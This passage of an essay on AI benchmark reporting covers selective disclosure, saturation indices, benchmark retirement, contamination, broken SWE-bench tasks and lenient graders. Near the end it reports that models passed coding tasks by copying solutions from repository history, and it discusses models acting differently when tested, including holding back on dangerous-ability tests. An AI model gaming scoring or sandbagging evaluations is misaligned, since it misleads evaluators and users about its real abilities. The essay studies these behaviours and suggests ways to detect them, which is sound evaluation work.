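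Llama 4 is an extreme example of variant selection. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Each score might be accurate for the variant that earned it, but a customer who downloads one model does not get all the variants behind the reported scores.

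### Arena's current rules

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per provider. Arena appears to have adopted neither proposal, based on its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which it updated on April 30, 2026. Providers may still test multiple variants, subject to capacity. Arena gives the results to the provider privately and removes the variant from the site. The provider can also withdraw a variant before its score stabilizes.

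The rules are stricter once a model is public. Arena lists only models that the public can use, and neither Arena nor the provider can stop the test of a public model or withhold its score. If Arena tested the model anonymously before release, it marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena planned to do this only when a provider tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers any released model that was tested privately first, but doesn't specify how many votes it needs.

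Arena also has a rule against one form of substitution. A provider that wants a leaderboard score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. That income is a reason to want the number of private tests made public, though it doesn't show that Arena favors its customers.

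### Benchmarks that developers leave out

If developers mostly reported the benchmarks their models did best on, those models should look more capable on reported benchmarks than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests this by estimating each model's general ability twice, once from nine recent benchmarks for which at least one of eight large AI companies had published a score, and once from ten for which none had. The models looked better on the reported benchmarks, but only by about two to three months of normal progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, and the difference was not statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37).

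This is some evidence against large, industry-wide selection. It is weaker evidence about selection by any one company, because a benchmark counted as reported if even one company had published a score on it. If a developer left out its own bad result on a benchmark its rivals reported, that benchmark still counted as reported. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could also have missed a modest effect.

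Sometimes a whole group of developers stops reporting a benchmark. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared Indian models with four leading ones: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. They found no published scores for any of the four on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. India's Sarvam-105B had scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test that the leading developers do report, Sarvam-105B scored 78.7 and the best of the four scored 94.1.

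The scores are most likely missing because of saturation. Strong models now score too high on MMLU and MATH-500 for the results to separate them. But Agarwal and Jain note that a developer may omit a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons. When their tables list a score as "not reported", the public record does not show whether the developer never ran the test, ran it and kept the result private, left it out on purpose, or had a model to which the test did not apply.

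An omission can even hide a strength. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in their comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, but Anthropic published no results for three other coding benchmarks in the same table. A reader who treated the missing scores as failures would wrongly conclude that the model was weak at coding. Agarwal and Jain make the same argument about Indian developers. In the areas they surveyed, ten of the 12 organizations in a government program had published no scores, but that does not show that their models are weak.

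A missing score suggests a bad result to the extent that developers omit bad results more often than good ones. Suppose a reader gives a model a 50% chance of failing a benchmark, then finds that the developer didn't report the result. If developers leave out 90% of their fails and 30% of their passes, the omission raises the chance of a fail to 75%. If they leave out 90% of both, because nobody finds the benchmark useful anymore, the chance stays at 50%. A missing score is therefore more suspicious when the developer reported the same benchmark for its previous model and its rivals still report it. If the developer had declared the benchmark in advance, the reader could treat a missing result as a broken commitment instead of having to guess why it was missing.

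It also helps when a company publicly explains why it no longer supports a benchmark. OpenAI gave its reasons when it withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and when it retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Outsiders could then assess those reasons separately from the scores. They can't do that with benchmarks that exist only inside a company. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the benchmark's contents or giving results for other companies' models. Readers can't tell how many other internal benchmarks OpenAI could have chosen from.

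### Listing every run

Suppose the bookkeeping developer ran its test ten times and got 184, 181, 180, 179, 178, 178, 177, 176, 175 and 172 correct answers. If it reported only the passes, readers would see the first three scores, which average 90.8%, and the model would seem to have reached 90% every time. The full list shows three passes in ten runs and an average of 89%. It also shows how much the scores vary, which readers need to know to judge whether 184 was lucky.

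Likewise, "passed four benchmarks" could mean four out of four or four out of ten. A useful list would give the model version, protocol, date and score for each test. It should also include unfinished runs and why they stopped, because a developer that can abandon a run after a bad start can select results without recording a fail.

Developers have fair objections to publishing every result. Many early runs are only for finding bugs, and scores for unreleased variants may reveal a company's plans. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping models anonymous before release. A developer could address both concerns by labeling the debugging runs and publishing the rest when it releases the model, with code names for the variants.

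Showing that the list is complete is harder. As with a declaration, someone other than the developer must keep the record. Arena already keeps one for tests on its own site, but its policy does not require it to publish the scores of variants that are never released.

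## When a benchmark no longer separates models

Leading developers have stopped reporting scores on some benchmarks, including MATH-500. In a recent comparison, the five best models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The best model solved five more of the 500 problems than the fifth-best, a difference that could easily be luck, so a buyer choosing among the five would learn almost nothing from their scores.

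*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition does not include human performance, because models that all beat humans may still differ clearly from one another.

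LiveBench, whose questions are regularly updated to limit contamination, is an example of stagnation. Its top five models scored within 1.1 points of one another, but at only about 79%. They may have shared a weakness that a later model will overcome. In slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say this can happen after a breakthrough in how developers build models, and cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example.

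The distinction between saturated and stagnated benchmarks matters to a developer deciding whether to replace one. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again, but a saturated one has no room left for better models to score higher. It is often hard to tell them apart because nobody knows exactly what the highest achievable score is. If 20% of LiveBench's answer keys were wrong, 79% would be about as high as a model could score by answering correctly. Faulty tests that reject correct solutions contributed to a similar plateau in scores on SWE-bench Verified.

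### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1, which they calculate in five steps:

1. Take the scores of the five best models as fractions, from *s*₁ for the best to *s*₅ for the fifth.
2. Replace the number of items *n* with a smaller "effective" number, *n*ₑ = *n*^0.5, the square root of *n*.
3. Estimate the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores: SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)]/*n*ₑ).
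4. Divide the difference by its standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.
5. Calculate the index: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

If the five models have the same score, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if the index is under 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above 0.9.

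Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the first model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%. The second step is unusual because the ordinary formula for a standard error uses the full number of items. The table shows the result with this step and with the ordinary formula.

| Items counted in the formula | Standard error | *R* | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 (the square root) | 6.0 points | 0.34 | 0.89 | High |
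| 1,000 (all of them) | 1.1 points | 1.88 | 0.03 | Low |

The same two scores therefore indicate high or low saturation depending on whether the formula takes the square root of the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues took it because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to dominate. That reason is practical rather than statistical, and the square root treats 1,000 items as if they held only as much information as 32.

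The choice also has large effects on real benchmarks. Since *R*² is proportional to the number of items counted, raising the published index to the power √*n* gives the full-sample index. The last column below shows this for the five examples that Akhtar and colleagues work through.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Published index | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
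| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | Under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | Under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | Under 0.001 (very low) |

The five example benchmarks here stay in the same order, but each one changes level. Across all 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two rankings (0.92), but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) kept their level. They say most changes were to a neighboring level, though three of the five examples move by two or three levels.

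Neither version of the index reliably tests whether models differ. The square-root version still classes a 1,000-item benchmark as highly saturated when the first and fifth models score 95% and 91.4%, although those scores are 3.2 standard errors apart by the ordinary formula. The full-sample version can understate saturation. If five models had the same true ability and the chance variation in their scores were independent, the best and worst scores would be about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, which corresponds to an index of 0.07, or low saturation.

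In the example with 95% and 93%, the highest and lowest scores of five equally good models would differ by at least two points about a third of the time by luck alone, so the scores give little reason to think that the first model is better than the fifth. Using the square root gives the right answer here, but mostly because it happens to offset the index's other bias.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

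Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches. They kept 60 text-based benchmarks with usable leaderboards. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size, language, answer format and who wrote the items.

By the published index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. This count depends on the square root, and it also mixes saturation with stagnation. The index has no term for the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in its place. LiveBench therefore has a higher index than MATH-500, even though the best models still miss a fifth of its questions. The study is better evidence of which benchmarks have more compressed scores than of how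 many have no room left for improvement.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old), but the trend was not statistically significant. The sample may understate the trend because most benchmarks had to appear in at least five recent developer reports to qualify, and developers may already have dropped some of the most saturated old ones.

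Benchmarks with more items had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. Scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.97 on a benchmark with 100 items and 0.70 on one with 10,000. A larger test can detect smaller differences between models, but the correlation doesn't show that adding items keeps their scores from converging.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated despite years of use. This suggests that expert authorship helps but doesn't prove it, because the study only observed existing benchmarks, and crowdsourced ones tended to be older. Expert-written benchmarks can also become saturated, as MATH-500 did, which Akhtar and colleagues list as written by experts.

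The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks, or between templated benchmarks and those with more varied wording. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference.

Akhtar and colleagues' most surprising conclusion is that hiding the test data does not appear to prevent saturation, and the slides list private test sets under "Myth Busting". But the sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, the difference would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, because with 29 of the 60 benchmarks highly saturated overall, four drawn at random would include no highly saturated ones about 6% of the time. Comparing the index values is more sensitive than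 counting, but with four private benchmarks it would still detect only a large difference.

The study therefore gives little evidence either way about private test sets. Developers also keep test sets private so that the items stay out of the training data. Models can saturate a private benchmark by learning the task rather than the items, in which case keeping it private has worked as intended.

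### The Benchmark Health Index

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, score benchmarks in a way that does take headroom into account. They collected results on 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and gave roughly equal weight to three measures:

- Discrimination combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the spread of the middle 80% of scores.
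- Anti-saturation is mostly the distance between the models' average score and 100%, with stronger models counting for more. A fifth of it comes from projecting the average score 30 days ahead.
- Impact is based on how many of the models report the benchmark, again with stronger models counting for more.

Zhu and colleagues avoid circularity by estimating each model's strength from all the benchmarks except the one they are scoring. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ranked first with a score of 0.685, while GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ranked 140th with 0.220.

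Zhu and colleagues checked the index by comparing seven benchmarks that researchers widely regard as saturated with five still in active use for the strongest models. The average index score was 0.225 for the saturated group and 0.605 for the active group. They call this face validity, which is fair because they chose the groups partly for their ceiling effects and presence in recent reports, and benchmarks with more headroom and wider adoption score higher on the index.

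The two studies can give different results for the same benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues rate LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as highly saturated, but its sixth version ranks sixth of 158 in the health index. The difference may be partly due to the versions and dates. Akhtar and colleagues also compare only the top five models, while Zhu and colleagues compare all the models that report a score. A benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones long after it stops separating the strong ones from each other.

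Wide adoption can also raise the overall rank of a benchmark that has little headroom. AIME 2025, a math competition, scores only 0.115 for anti-saturation but ranks 16th overall, partly because results were reported for 61 models. By contrast, the bookkeeping benchmark, which only one developer uses, would score close to zero for impact however good its problems were, so that developer should look at the other two measures separately.

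### What a pass on a saturated benchmark shows

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on AI evaluation and safety, that saturation depends on which models are compared and under what protocol. They add that saturation does not invalidate a benchmark, but makes a small difference in scores weaker evidence of a real difference in ability. How much that matters depends on what the developer wants to claim.

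Suppose the leading models now all score between 97% and 99% on the bookkeeping benchmark. The developer's model still solved 184 of the 200 problems, and the claim that it solves at least 180 is as true as before. Many tests are useful even though nearly every competent candidate passes them. But the announcement no longer makes the model look better than its rivals, and may make it look worse, since a customer could now get 97% elsewhere.

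If the rivals had instead scored between 90% and 94%, the developer could not have claimed to be ahead of them either. With 200 items, the difference between 92% and 95% is about 1.2 standard errors. A small benchmark may never have separated similar models, even when it was new and no model was close to the maximum score.

Saturated benchmarks are still useful for catching regressions, which are failures on tasks an earlier version could do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without good tests tend to find problems only after release, when fixing one failure creates others. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* distinguishes regression tests, which should have a pass rate near 100%, from capability tests, which should be hard enough to leave room for improvement.

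If one build of the bookkeeping model solves 199 problems and the next solves 190, both pass, but the developer should find out what broke before releasing the second. The test can't detect a large improvement, however, because a build that already solves 199 problems can gain only one more.

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as good news when the benchmark is valid, because it may mean that models have mastered the task. If the scores are high because of contamination or an easy shortcut, the same pass count is weak evidence of mastery. High scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

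On a test for a dangerous ability, a model must score below a set mark. Once the test is saturated, with every strong model scoring 95% on a chemistry test with a mark of 50%, for example, the developer can no longer use it to rule out a danger. The questions may cover only textbook knowledge, and the models may be little help in a laboratory, but the developer needs a harder or more realistic test to show that.

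### Retiring a declared benchmark

Retiring a benchmark gives a developer another chance to select its results. A developer whose model scores 179 could then decide that the benchmark is out of date. It could also keep an easy benchmark for years because its models always pass. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) worry more about the second problem. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, they argue that AI companies have little incentive to give up tests on which their models look good, and that benchmark authors may want to protect their earlier work.

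They propose seven grounds for retirement:

- saturation;
- contamination;
- unbalanced data that rewards a lazy strategy, such as always giving the most common answer;
- a high rate of errors in the answer key;
- a task that no longer matters;
- assumptions about real use that no longer hold;
- changes in the meaning of the task or its labels.

They deliberately set no thresholds and compare the list to case law, in which precedent and experience guide each decision. That suits a research community but gives too much freedom to a developer judging its own test. A developer that declares a benchmark should therefore set a numeric threshold for each ground that applies. The bookkeeping developer might commit to stop comparing models on its benchmark once five recent models from at least three companies all score above 97%, and to review the answer key if accountants dispute more than four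 of the 200 answers.

A developer that has already run a model on the declared benchmark should report that result before retiring the benchmark, and the retirement should take effect only with the next model.

San Joaquin and colleagues suggest partially retiring a benchmark when the developer can remove leaked items, rebalance the data or correct a few labels, and fully retiring it when the task itself is obsolete. When a benchmark is saturated, it is often better to keep it but change its role. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, did this in June when it removed IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, from the Intelligence Index it uses to rank models. The firm explained that IFBench no longer separated the leading models well enough, but said it would keep running the test on new releases.

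San Joaquin and colleagues also want a public report on each retirement that gives the reason, the timetable, the replacement and instructions for interpreting past results. In one of their partly fictional examples, users get six months' notice. If a benchmark's authors have disappeared or refuse to act, a government agency or industry group could retire it, and the authors could appeal. The EU's AI Office, for example, could keep a list of retired safety benchmarks.

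Akhtar and Reuel warn that benchmarks often go stale faster than regulators can revise fixed lists of them. They consider saturation most harmful when a benchmark also has known flaws, because it then creates false confidence that the question is settled. A regulation could avoid some of these problems by specifying which ability to test and how to choose a benchmark, and naming the benchmarks in a separate document that officials can revise more easily.

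A replacement benchmark for ranking models needs plenty of headroom. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the strongest models score only 0.1% to 10% when a benchmark is new, and calls a benchmark dead on arrival if they already score 80%. However, models that score near the bottom of the recommended range can also be hard to separate. On 200 items, scores of 1% and 2% are two and four passes, which separate models no better than scores of 98% and 99% do.

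Switching to a much harder benchmark suits rankings better than release decisions. If no model can solve more than 10% of a new set of bookkeeping problems, a pass mark of 90% would block every product, and passing at 8% would not show that a product is reliable. For release decisions, the developer needs problems that resemble its customers' work, nearly all of which a good enough model could solve. It could also keep a much harder set to track progress.

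### Running the old and new versions side by side

Replacing benchmarks often makes a record hard to follow. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the Intelligence Index went from version 4.0 in January 2026 to version 5.0.1 in November, with four new versions in September. By November, none of the ten tests in the January version was still in the index in its original form. In October, a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam, which had ranked first in the health index on data up to April.

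Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its index in September because the test was saturated. The firm explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, until progress made a change urgent. It also doubled the share of the index that comes from private test data, to 40%, to make the index harder to game. The index became more useful for choosing a current model but less useful for comparing one with last year's.

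A new version of an index can change a model's rank. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the index in fourth place in October, but lost that place within about a week, when Artificial Analysis updated the index (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*). If a company had advertised "fourth in the world" without giving the index version, the claim would have been out of date almost immediately.

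Developers can keep results comparable across versions of a benchmark by running both versions for a time on at least one old model and one new one. For example, the bookkeeping developer could write 200 harder problems for version 2.0 of its benchmark and test two builds on both versions.

| | Version 1.2 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Build 3.1.0 | 184 (92%) | 150 (75%) |
| Build 3.2.0 | 190 (95%) | 164 (82%) |

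If the developer had run only the old build on the old version and the new build on the new one, readers would see a fall from 92% to 82% and might conclude that the model had got worse. The other two scores show that the new version's problems are harder. The new build scored higher on both versions, which suggests that it is better, though neither difference is large enough on its own to rule out luck.

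Models can respond differently to the same change, so the developer should not use the table to convert old scores into new ones by subtracting 13 or 17 points. When Artificial Analysis updated its graders and one of its tests in August, most models moved by less than a point on the index, but one rose by 2.7 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Testing several models of different strengths on both versions would show how much the shift varies. The developer could also keep 50 of the old problems in the new version, so that later models are tested on some of the same problems as earlier ones, as long as it reports those 50 separately and monitors them for contamination.

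The old pass mark doesn't carry over to the new version of the benchmark either. Build 3.2.0 would fail a 90% mark on version 2.0, although it does better than its predecessor on both versions. The developer has to declare a new mark, and should do so before running the new build. It can run the old build first and use that result as a guide, since it already knows how well that build has served customers.

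San Joaquin and colleagues note that a benchmark is easier to replace than a training dataset, because evaluators can run the new test on existing models. This works only while those models remain available, so if a provider plans to withdraw a model, the developer should run the new benchmark on it before then. If only the scoring changes, the developer can mark saved answers again without running the model. Language models that grade answers can also be withdrawn. Artificial Analysis had to replace the graders for two of its tests during version 4.0 because the earlier models had been deprecated. A developer that relies on such a grader should have the old and new graders mark the same saved answers while it still has access to both.

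## When a recorded pass is not a real success

A developer can declare its benchmark in advance and report every run, but the pass count will still be misleading if some passes are not real successes. The bookkeeping developer's 184 passes could have any of six faults.

| Fault | Example in the bookkeeping test | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model met some of the problems in its training data. | Raises it |
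| Wrong answer key or faulty test | The key uses an old tax rate, and the model uses the current one. | Lowers it |
| Lenient grader | A grading model accepts a convincing explanation that ends in the wrong figure. | Raises it |
| Exploited scoring | The model lists five figures, and the script accepts the output because one of them matches. | Raises it |
| Test recognition | The model checks its sums more carefully when a problem looks like an exam question. | Can raise or lower it |
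| Weak construct validity | The problems test little besides arithmetic. | None, but the score supports a weaker claim |

Scoring faults in opposite directions can cancel out. If the key fails five correct answers and the script passes five wrong ones, the total is still 184, but the faults may not cancel out for a later model.

### Contamination

A model that saw a problem in training may recall the answer instead of working it out. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that compared models' performance on the coding problems most and least similar to training data. Across two sets of problems, the study found a gap of 32% to 62.5%. Recall may not explain the whole gap, since common types of problem may also be easier.

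A developer can check for contamination by searching its training data for the test items, although a simple search will miss translations and rewordings. Outsiders usually can't see the data, but they can compare a model's scores on problems written before and after its training data ended. A lower score on the newer problems may only mean that they are harder, so it helps to run the same comparison on an older model trained before either set was written. If the older model's score is lower on the newer problems by as much, contamination is probably not the cause.

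Outsiders can also try to make the model recite a benchmark item. If it recites the item, the model has seen that item before, though it might have solved the problem anyway. The model may also have learned something useful from an item it can't recite.

A developer that knows which items leaked should report a second score without them. Suppose 60 of the 200 problems were in the bookkeeping model's training data and it got all 60 right. That leaves 124 correct answers on the other 140, or 88.6%, which is below the pass mark.

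### The history of SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before the developers addressed it. The model changes the code and passes if the change satisfies the project's own tests, which the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. One test required the exact wording of a warning message, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them found a serious fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject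 valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks.

On August 13, 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

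Developers soon treated the benchmark as a standard measure of coding ability. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were responsible.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

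- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on particular details of the solution. One looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The true share of faulty tasks may be higher, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and an audit of failures will find few tests that are too lenient.

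GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A pass on such a task is better evidence of contamination than of skill.

OpenAI then looked for contamination across the whole benchmark. It gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to draw details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Because GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. All three tested models could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only one task's identification number, Gemini supplied the task's description and the exact fix. OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how much contamination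 had raised any model's score.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. Ganhotra criticizes the company for not publishing its task-by-task verdicts, which others could have used to recalculate old scores without the faulty tasks.

### The coding tests that followed

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. Many tests barely checked whether the requested feature worked. One test would have failed a correct solution because the test came from a version of the project that still contained a bug.

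OpenAI later audited the benchmark and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30%. It withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

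By then the best score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points on the sound ones, so at least 10 of the 80 points came from broken tasks. Lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, could explain many of those passes. Contamination may explain others. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it acknowledged in a note beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score that AI companies had seen evidence of memorization.

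Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indexes, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. DeepSWE is a set of 113 tasks from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects involved, which makes contamination less likely. The benchmark's hand-written tests check what the finished program does without requiring a particular implementation.

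In November 2026, *Multi-step SWE* introduced a benchmark in which agents must keep building on their own code. Experienced engineers reviewed every task in two rounds, and the benchmark includes only tasks that passed the second. This is better evidence of quality than SWE-bench Pro had when OpenAI recommended it, but it comes from the benchmark's own creators. Neither of the new tests seems to have had an outside audit on the scale of OpenAI's.

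### Wrong keys and lenient graders

Answer keys often contain errors in hard academic subjects, where few people can check them. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed the questions, reference solutions and models' answers from six benchmarks. For most of the reviewed answers that had been marked wrong, the fault was a bad key, a grading error or an unclear question. After the physicists corrected or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% on HLE-Physics, up from 47.3%. On CMT-Benchmark its average was 87.2%, compared with 61.0% before.

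The corrected scores cover only the questions that the physicists kept, so part of the rise may come from dropping questions that the model had failed. The rise may also be too large if the reviewers examined failures more closely than passes. A developer with limited time could start by checking questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. It should then check a random sample of the passes.

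A lenient grader has the opposite effect, and a developer can correct for it if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Suppose the bookkeeping developer had asked for explained answers and used a second language model to grade them. The answers that the grader accepts include most of the right ones and some of the wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × share of right answers accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of wrong answers accepted.

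Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted).

If the observed pass rate is 92% and the grader accepts 99% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the true success rate is (0.92 − 0.20)/(0.99 − 0.20) = 91.1%. If the grader instead accepts 40% of wrong answers, the true success rate is 88.1%.

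| Share of wrong answers accepted | True rate | Against a 90% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | Passes |
| 20% | 91.1% | Passes |
| 29% | 90.0% | Just passes |
| 40% | 88.1% | Fails |

The hard part is measuring what share of wrong answers the grader accepts. If people recheck 50 of the model's answers at random, they will find only four or five wrong ones, which is too few for a useful estimate. The developer could instead give the grader 100 answers already known to be wrong. If the grader accepted 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 13% to 29%, and the corrected score would lie between 90.0% and 91.8%. That range doesn't include any uncertainty in the 92%.

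The wrong answers should resemble the tested model's own mistakes. If the developer writes obviously wrong ones, the grader will look stricter than it is. The correction applies only to the total, so it can't identify which of the 184 passes are false.

Human labels remain necessary even with good statistical methods. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt explains that language models used as graders are biased in their own favor. Researchers can reduce the bias by combining the model's grades with a few human labels. But when the tested model is at least as good as the grader, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

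### Exploited scoring and test recognition

A model exploits the scoring when it gets a pass without doing the task. SWE-bench Pro made this easy because the software package for each task contained the project's full history, including the correct solution. Datacurve found that Claude had passed some tasks by reading that solution, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve has a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, but Artificial Analysis had also found models copying solutions from the history and dropped SWE-bench Pro for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

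Evaluators can detect exploits by reading transcripts of the passes, as auditors also do. Evaluators can also attack the scoring themselves before the test, for example by submitting an empty answer or one that lists every plausible figure. *Multi-step SWE* did this with its graders, found attacks that worked on early versions, and added checks to block them. Most of its tasks also use hidden test cases that differ from the public ones, so an agent can't pass by writing code that handles only the examples it has seen.

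Test recognition is harder to detect because the model may do the task properly but behave differently outside the test. During the `edit_only` task, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This shows that the model expected a grader, but not that it would have written worse code for a customer.

A model that behaves differently when tested could score too high or too low. If it takes more care in a bookkeeping test than in ordinary work, it will score higher than it deserves, and if it holds back in a test for a dangerous ability, it will look safer than it is. To check for this, evaluators can give a model two versions of the same tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the results. They can also compare test results with records of real use. References to a test in the model's reasoning are a useful warning, but their absence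 proves little, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

### Whether the items measure the claimed ability

A genuine pass can still be weak evidence of the ability claimed in the developer's announcement. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an engineer could complete 196 of the 500 tasks in under 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. All 500 tasks came from 12 Python projects. Even with perfect grading, a high score would mainly show skill at short fixes in well-known Python code, a narrower ability than software engineering.

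Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the creators of benchmarks deal with construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed language model benchmark. Their main counts were:

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability that the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
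| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
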